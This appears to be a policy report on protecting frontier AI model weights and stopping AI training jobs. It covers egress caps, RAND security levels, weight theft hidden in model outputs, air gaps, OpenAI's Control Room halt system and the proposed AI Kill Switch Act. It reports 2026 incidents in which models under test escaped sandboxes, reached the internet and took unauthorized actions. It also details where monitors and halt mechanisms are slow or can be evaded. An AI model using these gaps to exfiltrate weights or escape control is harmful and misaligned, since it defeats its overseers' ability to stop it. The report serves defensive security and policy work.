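NVIDIA recommends a link of at least 200 gigabits per second between a cluster and its owner's outside network. At that speed, a thief could copy out a terabyte of model weights in 40 seconds, too quickly for anyone to react. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take about nine days, giving staff time to notice the traffic and stop it.

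Compression shortens that time. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will copy only 4 bits of each weight, since models still work fairly well at that precision. As a safety margin, it also recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory.

That margin now looks sensible, because a thief can compress a model further than a company would for everyday use. The company needs the compressed model to run quickly straight away, but the thief can spend weeks repairing it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its original training used. Its score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

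A model with 7 billion weights did much worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. They suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold, but measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the model worked. The last column of the table is therefore a cautious assumption for defenders, since nobody seems to have shown that a trillion-weight model still works after such compression.

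A thief can also send the weights out slowly, which is harder to notice among ordinary traffic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that normal monitoring methods may not cope with the amount of data in AI clusters. But Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a model stolen over several years may be worth little by the time the thief has all of it.

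### RAND's security levels

RAND drew on interviews with about 30 security and AI experts to define five security levels (SLs) for model weights. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main requirements for networks and storage |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt weights in storage and on untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keep weights on servers, and allow access only from the internal network |
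| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Keep weights in a few central places, and stop authorised staff from copying them freely |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Separate the weights physically, and limit all outgoing connections in hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the network completely, or keep weights in sealed devices that can't release them |

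At SL3, researchers can run any code on the weights if the system limits total output, for example to 1% of the weights' size per year. RAND also suggests giving each of up to 50 researchers a quota of one gigabyte a month. For a one-terabyte model, 50 full quotas would total 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model's size, so a company would have to set the quotas much lower to stay within 1%.

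At SL4, the limit covers every connection, and the suggested cap is 5% of the model's size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, or an average of 12.7 kilobits per second (the last row of the earlier table). The limit has to be in hardware, such as a slow cable, because an intruder who controls the servers could change a software setting.

SL5 allows no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network by any route, including discs and paper. At that rate a one-terabyte model would take 20 months to leave, but the 144-gigabyte version would take only three. RAND therefore also requires that several people approve each removal and that each storage device hold at most a hundredth of the weights.

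RAND's experts disagreed about limiting output. Some considered it extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and very disruptive. They agreed much more about the value of confidential computing.

### Serving the public under a cap

The disagreement makes sense for a model with many users, because its answers to them must also leave over the network. If each person receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, an allowance of 50 gigabytes a year (137 megabytes a day) is enough for about 4,600 people. A service with 100 million daily users would need about 22,000 separate installations, each with its own copy of the weights and its own allowance.

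Giving each server its own daily allowance for outgoing data would weaken the protection if an attacker controlled many servers. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the model from each. For a one-terabyte model, each server would have to leak only 100 megabytes, which would take about 18 hours within the daily allowance. A company therefore also needs to monitor the total data leaving all its servers and prevent one intruder from taking over many of them.

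Even if a company lets only normal answers out, an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in them. Brown and colleagues estimated how long it would take to steal a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights this way. They assumed that the thief had 200,000 fake accounts and could use a tenth of the data in each answer to carry the weights.

| What each account receives per day | Original weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
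|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same, plus one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

If the company had a one-in-1,000 chance of catching the thief each day, the text-only theft would have a 0.2% chance of succeeding without compression (0.999^6,000) and an 83% chance with it. These estimates are rough because the 32-fold compression is more than the small model withstood without a clear loss of quality, and because the calculation assumes that sending more data doesn't make the thief easier to catch.

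Based on the table, a company can also limit egress by producing images and speech on separate servers and having the language model send them only text. The machines that hold the language model's weights then need much less outgoing bandwidth.

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose checking the model's answers for hidden data. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A trusted server with the same weights, prompt and seed can therefore recompute the answer almost exactly. If an intruder has changed words to hide data, the answer will differ from the recomputed one. Small differences between chips and software still leave a few tokens uncertain, and the intruder can hide data only in those tokens.

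On a model with 30 billion weights, this left less than 0.5% of the answers' data available to a thief. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. Compressing the model from 8 bits per weight to 1.15 would cut that to about 29 days. The checking server also needs the weights, so the company has another copy to guard.

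If the theft succeeds anyway, a watermark could help trace it. Brown and colleagues hid a code in one layer of a model to record the time and place of the copy. The code took a tenth of a second to add and survived some further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic introduced limits on egress in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4, as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is separate from RAND's scale. The limits restrict data leaving the systems that hold the weights, and security software can block unusual traffic. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other new protections.

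The company expects to lower the limits until it is very difficult to steal the weights before someone notices. It says the work has already helped because staff had to find out what data leave its systems and why. An employee who needs access to the weights must also use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires.

ASL-3 is not meant to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, or insiders who can already get access to the weights, though RAND's SL3 does cover insiders. Anthropic requires equivalent security from outside companies that host its models, but its published examples of the requirements don't include egress limits. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the company meets its own standard.

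No leading laboratory seems to have published the egress limit it uses. Secrecy may help security, but it means outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to steal the weights.

### Work toward SL5

In 2024 RAND said that no one could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 it published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft is designed to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

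The draft puts a company's most sensitive systems on a network that has no outside connections and can cover several sites. Researchers work on this network. Inside it are smaller Weight Enclaves, where all training and use of the protected models take place. Each enclave stays in one building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even to the rest of the isolated network.

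To stay within the limit, an enclave can send out a short result and keep the model's long reasoning inside. It can also send a plan for an experiment to a weaker model outside. This works only if the weights are much larger than the useful results.

The design mainly suits a company that uses its best models for its own research. Nothing on the isolated network accepts connections from the public, so the draft doesn't solve the problem of serving millions of customers at SL5. RAND proposed solving it with a sealed device that holds the weights, accepts prompts and returns only answers, but knew of no working example.

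The draft's acknowledgments include the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, but this doesn't mean either company has adopted it. The US government is working on standards too. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a first public draft written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach the top level.

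### When a company has to move whole models

Strict egress limits conflict with multi-site training. A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so a link that can exchange full gradients every few seconds can also carry the weights in a few seconds. Training methods that communicate less don't remove the problem. In Google's simulation, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second between data centers, enough to carry a one-terabyte model in under three hours. That bandwidth is about 66,000 times RAND's example limit for SL4.

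Serving creates similar traffic. A company has to send the weights to each new serving site, and Moonshot's plan for separate prefill and decode clusters would send an average of 13 gigabits of cache data per second between them. An intruder who disguised weights as cache data could send a terabyte over that link in ten minutes.

One solution is to treat all the sites as a single protected area. The sites authenticate each other and encrypt the traffic between them, and the company limits only the connections that lead outside. Training can then run at full speed, but every site needs equally good security, because an intruder at the weakest one could copy the weights from there or use the fast links to reach the others. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether any long-distance link can be made safe against the most capable states, even with two encryption devices from different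 suppliers.

Confidential computing could make a copied weight file useless. The weights would be encrypted in transit and in storage, and only approved chips running approved code could decrypt them, so an intruder who controlled the server would still not have the key. Current hardware falls short. Thiergart and colleagues note that some protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the server's main processor, and that commercial designs don't try to withstand physical attacks.

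A company can also keep full copies at fewer sites. It could train and store its most capable model at one site and run less sensitive models elsewhere, or give each site only some of the model's layers. Either way, the company loses the resilience of having several complete copies.

The SL5 draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires staff to carry any large transfer on encrypted drives. This is practical for delivering a finished model but much harder for training, and Thiergart and colleagues say it may rule out multi-site training runs. They suggest that reinforcement learning might work with one exchange a day. In pre-training, Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design takes 4.8 seconds per update, so daily exchanges would be 18,000 updates apart, compared with 500 steps in DiLoCo's main experiment.

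### Models that no participant can copy

Egress limits make little sense for most decentralised training, because the participants already have the model. Everyone who contributed to Covenant-72B, for example, held a complete copy.

Pluralis wants to train models that participants can use but not copy. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposes that contributors earn the right to use a model, or to sell access to it, according to how much computing power they supplied. Those rights would lose their value if anyone could copy the finished model and run it more cheaply in an ordinary data center. The scheme therefore requires that extracting a usable copy take more computation than training the model from scratch.

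Even if each participant gets only a few layers of a model, someone could collect different layers over time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes repeatedly changing neighbouring parts of the model in ways that cancel out, so that parts copied at different times should not work together. Suppose one part outputs 3 and the next multiplies it by 4, giving 12. The system could change the first part to output 6 and the second to multiply by 2, which still gives 12. But an old copy of the first part combined with a new copy of the second would give 6. The real method makes this kind of change to large tables of numbers.

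In tests on models with billions of weights, up to 10,000 such changes did not affect performance. The paper also estimates that repairing a collection of mismatched parts would take about as much computation as training a new model.

The changes don't protect against someone who holds every part at the same moment, because those parts still fit together. A participant could try to collect them all by joining under many names. Participants in Pluralis-8B also had to trust Pluralis, since its machines held every part.

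Brown and colleagues studied a similar defence, which repeatedly rotates weights inside a layer. They found that an attacker could undo the rotation and make one layer useful again with only tens of training steps, though recovering the whole model this way seemed much harder. They tested different changes from those in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, so their result doesn't disprove its claim, but it shows that weights can look scrambled and still be fairly easy to recover.

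## Cutting clusters off from the internet, and stopping them

An egress limit slows a theft but leaves the cluster connected to the internet. A company can also remove some or all of those connections. How many it can remove depends on what the cluster is used for, because researchers need software and data from outside, and users need to be able to reach a public service.

### Degrees of isolation

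With filtered egress, a firewall at the edge of the cluster blocks outgoing connections unless the destination is on an approved list. Jobs can still fetch software from a known library, copy checkpoints to storage and send logs to a monitoring service, so most research continues as before. Staff have to maintain the list, and jobs fail when they need something that isn't on it. Because the firewall filters mainly by destination, data can still leave through an approved service that lets its users store files or forward messages.

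An approved proxy is stricter. A job sends its request to the proxy, which checks it, fetches the page or program and passes back the result. Researchers can then use selected websites without giving the GPU servers a route to the internet. The proxy must decrypt encrypted traffic to inspect it, which adds delay. Even a proxy that permits only reading lets a little data out, because a request for a web page can contain text. The proxy also connects to both networks and usually serves many jobs, so one flaw can affect them all.

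A company can avoid live requests by keeping an offline copy of the web. Staff download pages, software and documentation in advance, check them, and store them inside the cluster. At 100 gigabits per second, a copy of 100 terabytes takes a little over two hours to load. A model can practise searching this copy, and scores are easier to compare because the pages are the same for each attempt at a task. But the copy goes out of date, and websites that need a login or respond to what a visitor types won't work unless engineers build imitations of them.

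A one-way link, or data diode, enforces the direction of traffic in hardware. The fibre has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A diode pointing into the cluster can deliver data and software, but nobody can use it to take weights out. One pointing out of the cluster can send logs to a monitoring team, but nobody can use it to send commands in.

The receiver can't report a lost packet, so the sender has to repeat everything or add redundant data. Suppose a link loses one packet in a million at random. A one-terabyte file takes about 667 million packets of 1,500 bytes, so about 667 would be lost. Sending the whole file twice reduces the chance that any packet is lost both times to less than 0.1%, but doubles the transfer time. Remote logins are impossible because they need traffic both ways, and installing a second diode in the opposite direction restores a two-way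 connection.

A true air gap has no network connection to the outside. Researchers can train on whatever is already inside and carry the results out on drives. That can move a lot of data, since one 20-terabyte drive a day averages about 1.9 gigabits per second. The main drawback is delay, because staff have to work on site, can't begin repairs remotely, and must bring in every security update by hand. Drives can also bring in harmful software. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, probably reached Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz on USB drives.

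### The argument over air gaps

In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI proposed six protections, one of which was that AI systems should be able to work offline, away from untrusted networks. It agreed that separating networks is a powerful protection, especially for the control systems of critical infrastructure, but called "airgap" an "underspecified term" that underplays the compromises connected systems require. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI argued that models have to be online to be useful to ChatGPT's users and to researchers.

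Two companies might both call their clusters air-gapped even though one cluster has a private link to another site and the other lets administrators log in from home. It would be more useful for each company to specify which connections it has removed.

Cutting a cluster off from the internet limits its usefulness much more for serving than for training, because a training run has no users who need to reach it. Partly for this reason, RAND and the SL5 Task Force both want the most sensitive systems on a completely isolated network. Physical isolation also avoids relying on a firewall, which protects a cluster only if its rules and software are right.

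Capable models strengthen the case for strict separation. Network isolation used to be mainly a defence against outsiders, but a model that can find unknown software flaws could attack from inside the network and try far more possible weaknesses than a person could.

### What the laboratories changed in 2026

In 2026, models being tested or trained at several laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reached the internet from environments that were supposed to be closed, and some broke into other organisations' systems. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the concern that followed in Congress.

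OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from producing output in any research job that could run code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a narrower way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one. By August 18 it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold while smaller runs and tests continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports.

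OpenAI then rebuilt its research network. Any job that runs code written by a model now needs a stronger sandbox, a closed environment that limits the files, tools and networks the job can use. The company set up its network controls so that breaking into one job, or one supporting service, is not enough to reach the internet. It also reduced permanent access rights and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

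Having fewer shared services reduces the chance that one of them will develop a flaw that lets a job out. If ten services each had an independent 1% chance per month of developing such a flaw, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%. With two services, it would be about 21%. A second independent barrier also helps, because a job would then have to get through both.

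OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models being watched. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

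In September, another model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

On October 23, OpenAI went further and ended live internet access in frontier training. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) presents the decision as a response to the series of incidents. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and security on the internet itself. This is a large change from OpenAI's 2024 position, at least for training.

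The new design has three layers. A sandbox limits what a job may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer beneath it, and a boundary around the cluster blocks the internet. OpenAI continually tests these layers by having teams of its strongest models try to get out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks among the models' findings. It is much better to find such flaws in a test than in a training run, but they show that careful engineers had left several openings, and testing cannot prove that none remain.

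Orders to stop a job still have to get through OpenAI's boundary, so it isn't strictly an air gap. The boundary also covers only the research stage. Before a release, employees use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk and relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring from then on. Training offline therefore delays a model's first contact with the internet until the company has tested it more.

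In October, Anthropic took the comparable step of cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the restriction is due to last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic had already paused some training over the summer and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also announced plans for an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

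### A central halt order

OpenAI's monitors detected the September problem within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. Stopping the job took two and a half hours. That seems well over the limit in the August rules, which gave staff 30 minutes to clear a serious alert or pause the work.

The company has since built a central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. These include reinforcement learning, evaluations and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a stop works:

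1. A monitoring program finds a problem and sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
2. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
3. The job next asks a model for more output, as it must do constantly to keep working.
4. The software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request.

The last step can take up to 35 seconds because the software caches recent permissions instead of looking them up for every request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. Researchers don't need to build a stop function into their programs, because the check happens in the software that all jobs share.

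Control Room is designed to fail closed. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all the requests it covers until Control Room works again. An intruder can't keep a job running just by crashing the control system, though crashing it would stop all of OpenAI's frontier research. Control Room already covers all frontier research jobs, and OpenAI is extending it to others. OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system with separate procedures for withdrawing a model.

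A large group of agents can do far more in 35 seconds than a person can. OpenAI once used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. If each wrote 50 tokens per second, that many agents could produce 17.5 million tokens before the order took full effect.

Shutdown time is also measured only from when a person or program decides to stop the job. In September, most of the time passed between the alert and the stop, so a faster switch would have helped only if the decision had been faster too. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet. This causes some unnecessary stops. For example, a monitor that checked a million sessions a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would interrupt ten harmless sessions daily.

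Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what the model has already done. A program it started may keep running on an ordinary processor, and a file it sent elsewhere stays there. Staff then need other ways to intervene.

### Power, network and credentials

| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power to the racks | All computing on them | Copies at other sites |
| Cut the outside connection | Service to users, and data entering or leaving | Training and other work inside |
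| Cut the workload network | Jobs that need many servers | Models that fit in one server |
| Revoke credentials | New requests that need those credentials | Programs already running, and some open sessions |

Cutting power is the most certain way to stop a machine, if no battery or generator takes over. Weights saved in storage survive, but the job loses all progress since its last checkpoint. If 100,000 GPUs save their work once an hour, a cut at a random moment wastes about 50,000 GPU-hours on average, or $150,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, which is little compared with the cost of a frontier run. A sudden cut also erases the GPUs' memory, which investigators might need, and in a shared building it could affect other customers.

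Operators can use the management controllers to switch off particular servers instead of the whole building. This depends on the management network, so staff who disconnect everything at once may lose the ability to turn machines off remotely. It would usually be better to cut the outside connection first and keep the management network running until the machines are off. If an intruder controls the management network, someone has to cut the power at a physical breaker.

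Cutting the outside connection stops data from leaving and keeps the evidence intact, but the model can keep running inside the cluster. Cutting the workload network stops ordinary synchronous training but not smaller jobs. For example, DeepSeek v3 takes up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, so a single server with eight H200 GPUs, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, could still run it on its own.

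Revoking credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) is the most selective method because it can remove one user, job or company without disturbing the rest. How quickly it works depends on how often each system checks credentials. Control Room can take effect within 35 seconds because its permissions need constant renewal, but a system that checks a password only at login may leave an open session running for hours.

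All these methods depend on the equipment responding to commands. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, questioned that assumption in a speech reported in TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. Ho said that much safety work is in software and "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware". Ho wants kill switches built into the hardware, an idea related to proposals for chips that stop working when a licence expires.

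### When the job survives losing its parts

Engineers design training jobs to survive failures, which makes a partial shutdown less effective. Newer networks route around failed equipment, and management software may restart a failed job automatically. If an operator kills the programs but doesn't cancel the job in the scheduler, it may be running again a few minutes later.

With Decoupled DiLoCo, a training run split into eight equal groups with a quorum of one could continue at an eighth of its former speed after an operator switched off seven of them. Switching off the syncer would end the exchanges between groups, but each group might keep training its own copy of the model unless the operator stopped it too.

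A halt order therefore has to reach every group. If each of eight groups had an independent 99% chance of receiving it, the chance that all of them did would be about 92%. With 1,000 groups, it would be almost zero. Requiring each group to keep renewing its permission to continue avoids this problem, because a group that loses contact then stops instead of carrying on.

However, that rule works against fault tolerance, because every group that briefly lost its connection would also stop, even if nothing else was wrong. A company could allow a grace period, but a problem could then continue until it ended. A single company can make this compromise because it chooses the software for all its sites.

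### Runs without a single switch

In a peer-to-peer run, many people own the machines and no one can switch them all off. The 2024 paper that proposed Protocol Learning called this the "no-off problem". If each participant holds a complete copy of the model, as in the Covenant-72B run, training could continue more slowly even if a government made half of them leave. Even if everyone stopped, anyone who had saved a checkpoint could restart training with new participants.

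A run that splits the model into layers is easier to interrupt, at least while it is small. Macrocosmos' Orion test used 48 GPUs to hold three copies of the model, each spread across 16 GPUs. Suppose each GPU in a copy held a different part of the model, and every GPU had an independent 50% chance of going offline. The chance of losing all three copies of a given part would be 0.5^3, or 12.5%, and the chance of losing at least one of the 16 parts would be 1 − 0.875^16, or 88%. With ten copies, the chance of losing at least one part would be under 2%. The remaining machines could still recover a lost part if someone had saved it.

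Existing projects are less independent than this suggests. Macrocosmos ended the Orion run itself. Pluralis could end a run by refusing to renew the machines' credentials. The Covenant run relied on cloud storage and a leading validator, and a court could order the companies behind them to stop. The participants might then organise replacements, but they would have to find each other again and agree on them.

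Future projects could remove some of these central points, though they would still need hardware and electricity. Eight B200 GPUs are normally in a data center, often a rented one, and the building's owner can disconnect them. Participants also need a reason to stay. If a network pays them in a digital currency and that currency's price collapses, many will probably rent their GPUs to someone else.

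A large peer-to-peer run is therefore hard for any one authority to stop quickly, but several authorities could make it much slower and more expensive. A finished model is harder to stop. Covenant AI has already published its model's weights, so shutting down the network would not affect the copies people have downloaded.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the first of the year's incidents.

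The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. It would have to consider gradual measures, such as slowing a model, giving it less computing power, disabling one ability or returning users to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill would cover companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power, at market prices for cloud computing. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is 33 million GPU-hours, or 100 days on about 14,000 GPUs. CISA would revise these definitions every year. The bill exempts organisations that provide a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

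The department could order a shutdown, or a milder response, after a "covered incident". The bill gives four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
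- The system escapes control, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and operating records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, which would not suspend the order, and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The penalty for violating the emergency rules could reach $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year, but only about 15% for one that takes in $50 billion.

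Supporters argue that no law now guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. One supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu also expects that companies able to stop their agents will release products faster and win more customers. In September, OpenAI, a leading company, took hours to stop one job, which supports the case for requiring a shutdown capability.

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raised the question of what could go wrong with a government switch, but named opponents seem to have published little detailed criticism of the bill's text. The text suggests several objections. The fourth kind of incident includes any case in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which could describe a fairly ordinary fault. A mistaken order could cut off businesses that depend on the model, possibly for days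 while the company appealed. A shutdown system is also a target, because someone who could forge an order might disable a widely used service.

Under the bill as introduced, the department could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident had already occurred, not merely because a model looked dangerous. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as authority over models that the government considers too dangerous.

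The bill also fits the 2026 incidents poorly. Its list of required abilities includes output and user access but not training, and an unreleased model has no users to cut off. "Shut down such technology" might include a training job, but the wording is not explicit. Covered incidents exclude anything that happens during structured testing, when some of the 2026 incidents began. The government could argue that a test no longer counts as a test once the model leaves its controlled environment, but a court might disagree. An amendment could settle both points by adding training to the list and covering tests that affect outside systems.

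Peer-to-peer projects would almost certainly fall outside the bill, since none comes close to the required revenue or computing power. A company that publishes its model's weights could shut down its own service but not other people's copies. The bill requires CISA to consider how companies release their weights when it revises the definitions, but provides no way to shut down those copies.

In August, Lieu called for Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill does not seem to have passed either chamber by early December. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

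## Rules that depend on cluster size and link speed

The AI Kill Switch Act would single out large developers by their revenue and how much they spend on computing. Other rules, most of them only proposed, depend on how fast a cluster can calculate, how fast its links are, or how many operations went into training a model.

### Why regulators look at hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says computing power is attractive to regulators because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains the first three properties. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so governments can find them. Export controls can keep advanced chips from particular buyers. Regulators can count operations to estimate roughly how capable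 a model will be. Finished models are much harder to control because they are easy to copy.

Rules based on cluster size mainly apply to training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers.

Cluster size is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits per number. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find sites with 1,000, and they expect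 detection to become quite difficult below 100.

Small sites are harder to find because they use less electricity. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, barely more than one of today's racks draws. Power readings alone also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would lead to false alarms.

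### What counted as a cluster in US rules

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, told owners of very large clusters to report where they were and how much computing power they had. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) sets three conditions, all of which had to hold:

- The machines were physically in a single data center.
- Networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively". Two machines count as connected in this way if a chain of links joins them, even if they have no direct link.
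- The cluster had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

These conditions applied until the Department of Commerce wrote its own. The order did not specify the numerical precision of the operations. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so the limit was about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,000 at 8 bits. That is roughly 620 or 310 GB200 racks.

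The single-site condition left a gap for multi-site training. A company with two sites of 6 × 10^19 operations per second each would have had more than 10^20 in total but no cluster to report, even if fast private fibre joined them. A separate rule partly closed this gap by requiring developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, wherever the chips were. A cluster exactly at the size limit, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would take 29 days to do 10^26 operations.

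In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a lasting version of the reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal dropped the single-site condition and raised the link speed to over 300 gigabits per second, so the two sites in the example would count as one cluster if the fibre between them was fast enough. Companies would send a quarterly notice that included their plans for the next six months, and would answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the limits.

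Neither the order nor the proposed rule explains exactly what the link speed measures. OpenAI's example network gives each GPU eight links of 100 gigabits per second. That network is above both limits if speed is counted per GPU, but above neither if it is counted per link, because the lower limit covers only speeds "over 100". President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the proposed rule no longer had an order to carry out.

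### Counting the whole training run

The main AI laws now in force set thresholds by training compute and do not define a cluster. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". According to Ansari, the developer of such a model must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Rahman summarises its duties as transparency, incident reporting and a ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. GPT-5, trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

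A developer can't get below these thresholds by rearranging the hardware, because 10^26 operations is the same total whether they run at one site or a thousand. Under the revoked US order, by contrast, a company could have legally avoided reporting its clusters by building smaller ones. But the newer rules require governments to trust the developer's own count, and Ansari found that neither the EU nor the US had set up an independent technical way to check it.

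A fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful over time, because better training methods produce equally capable models with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in about four years at the slow end of that range, or in just over one year at the fast end.

### A much lower limit in a proposed treaty

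Scher and colleagues, who, like Rahman and Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combine both kinds of rule in a draft treaty. The treaty, which the US and China would lead, is meant to stop anyone from building an AI that far surpasses humans. No government has adopted it.

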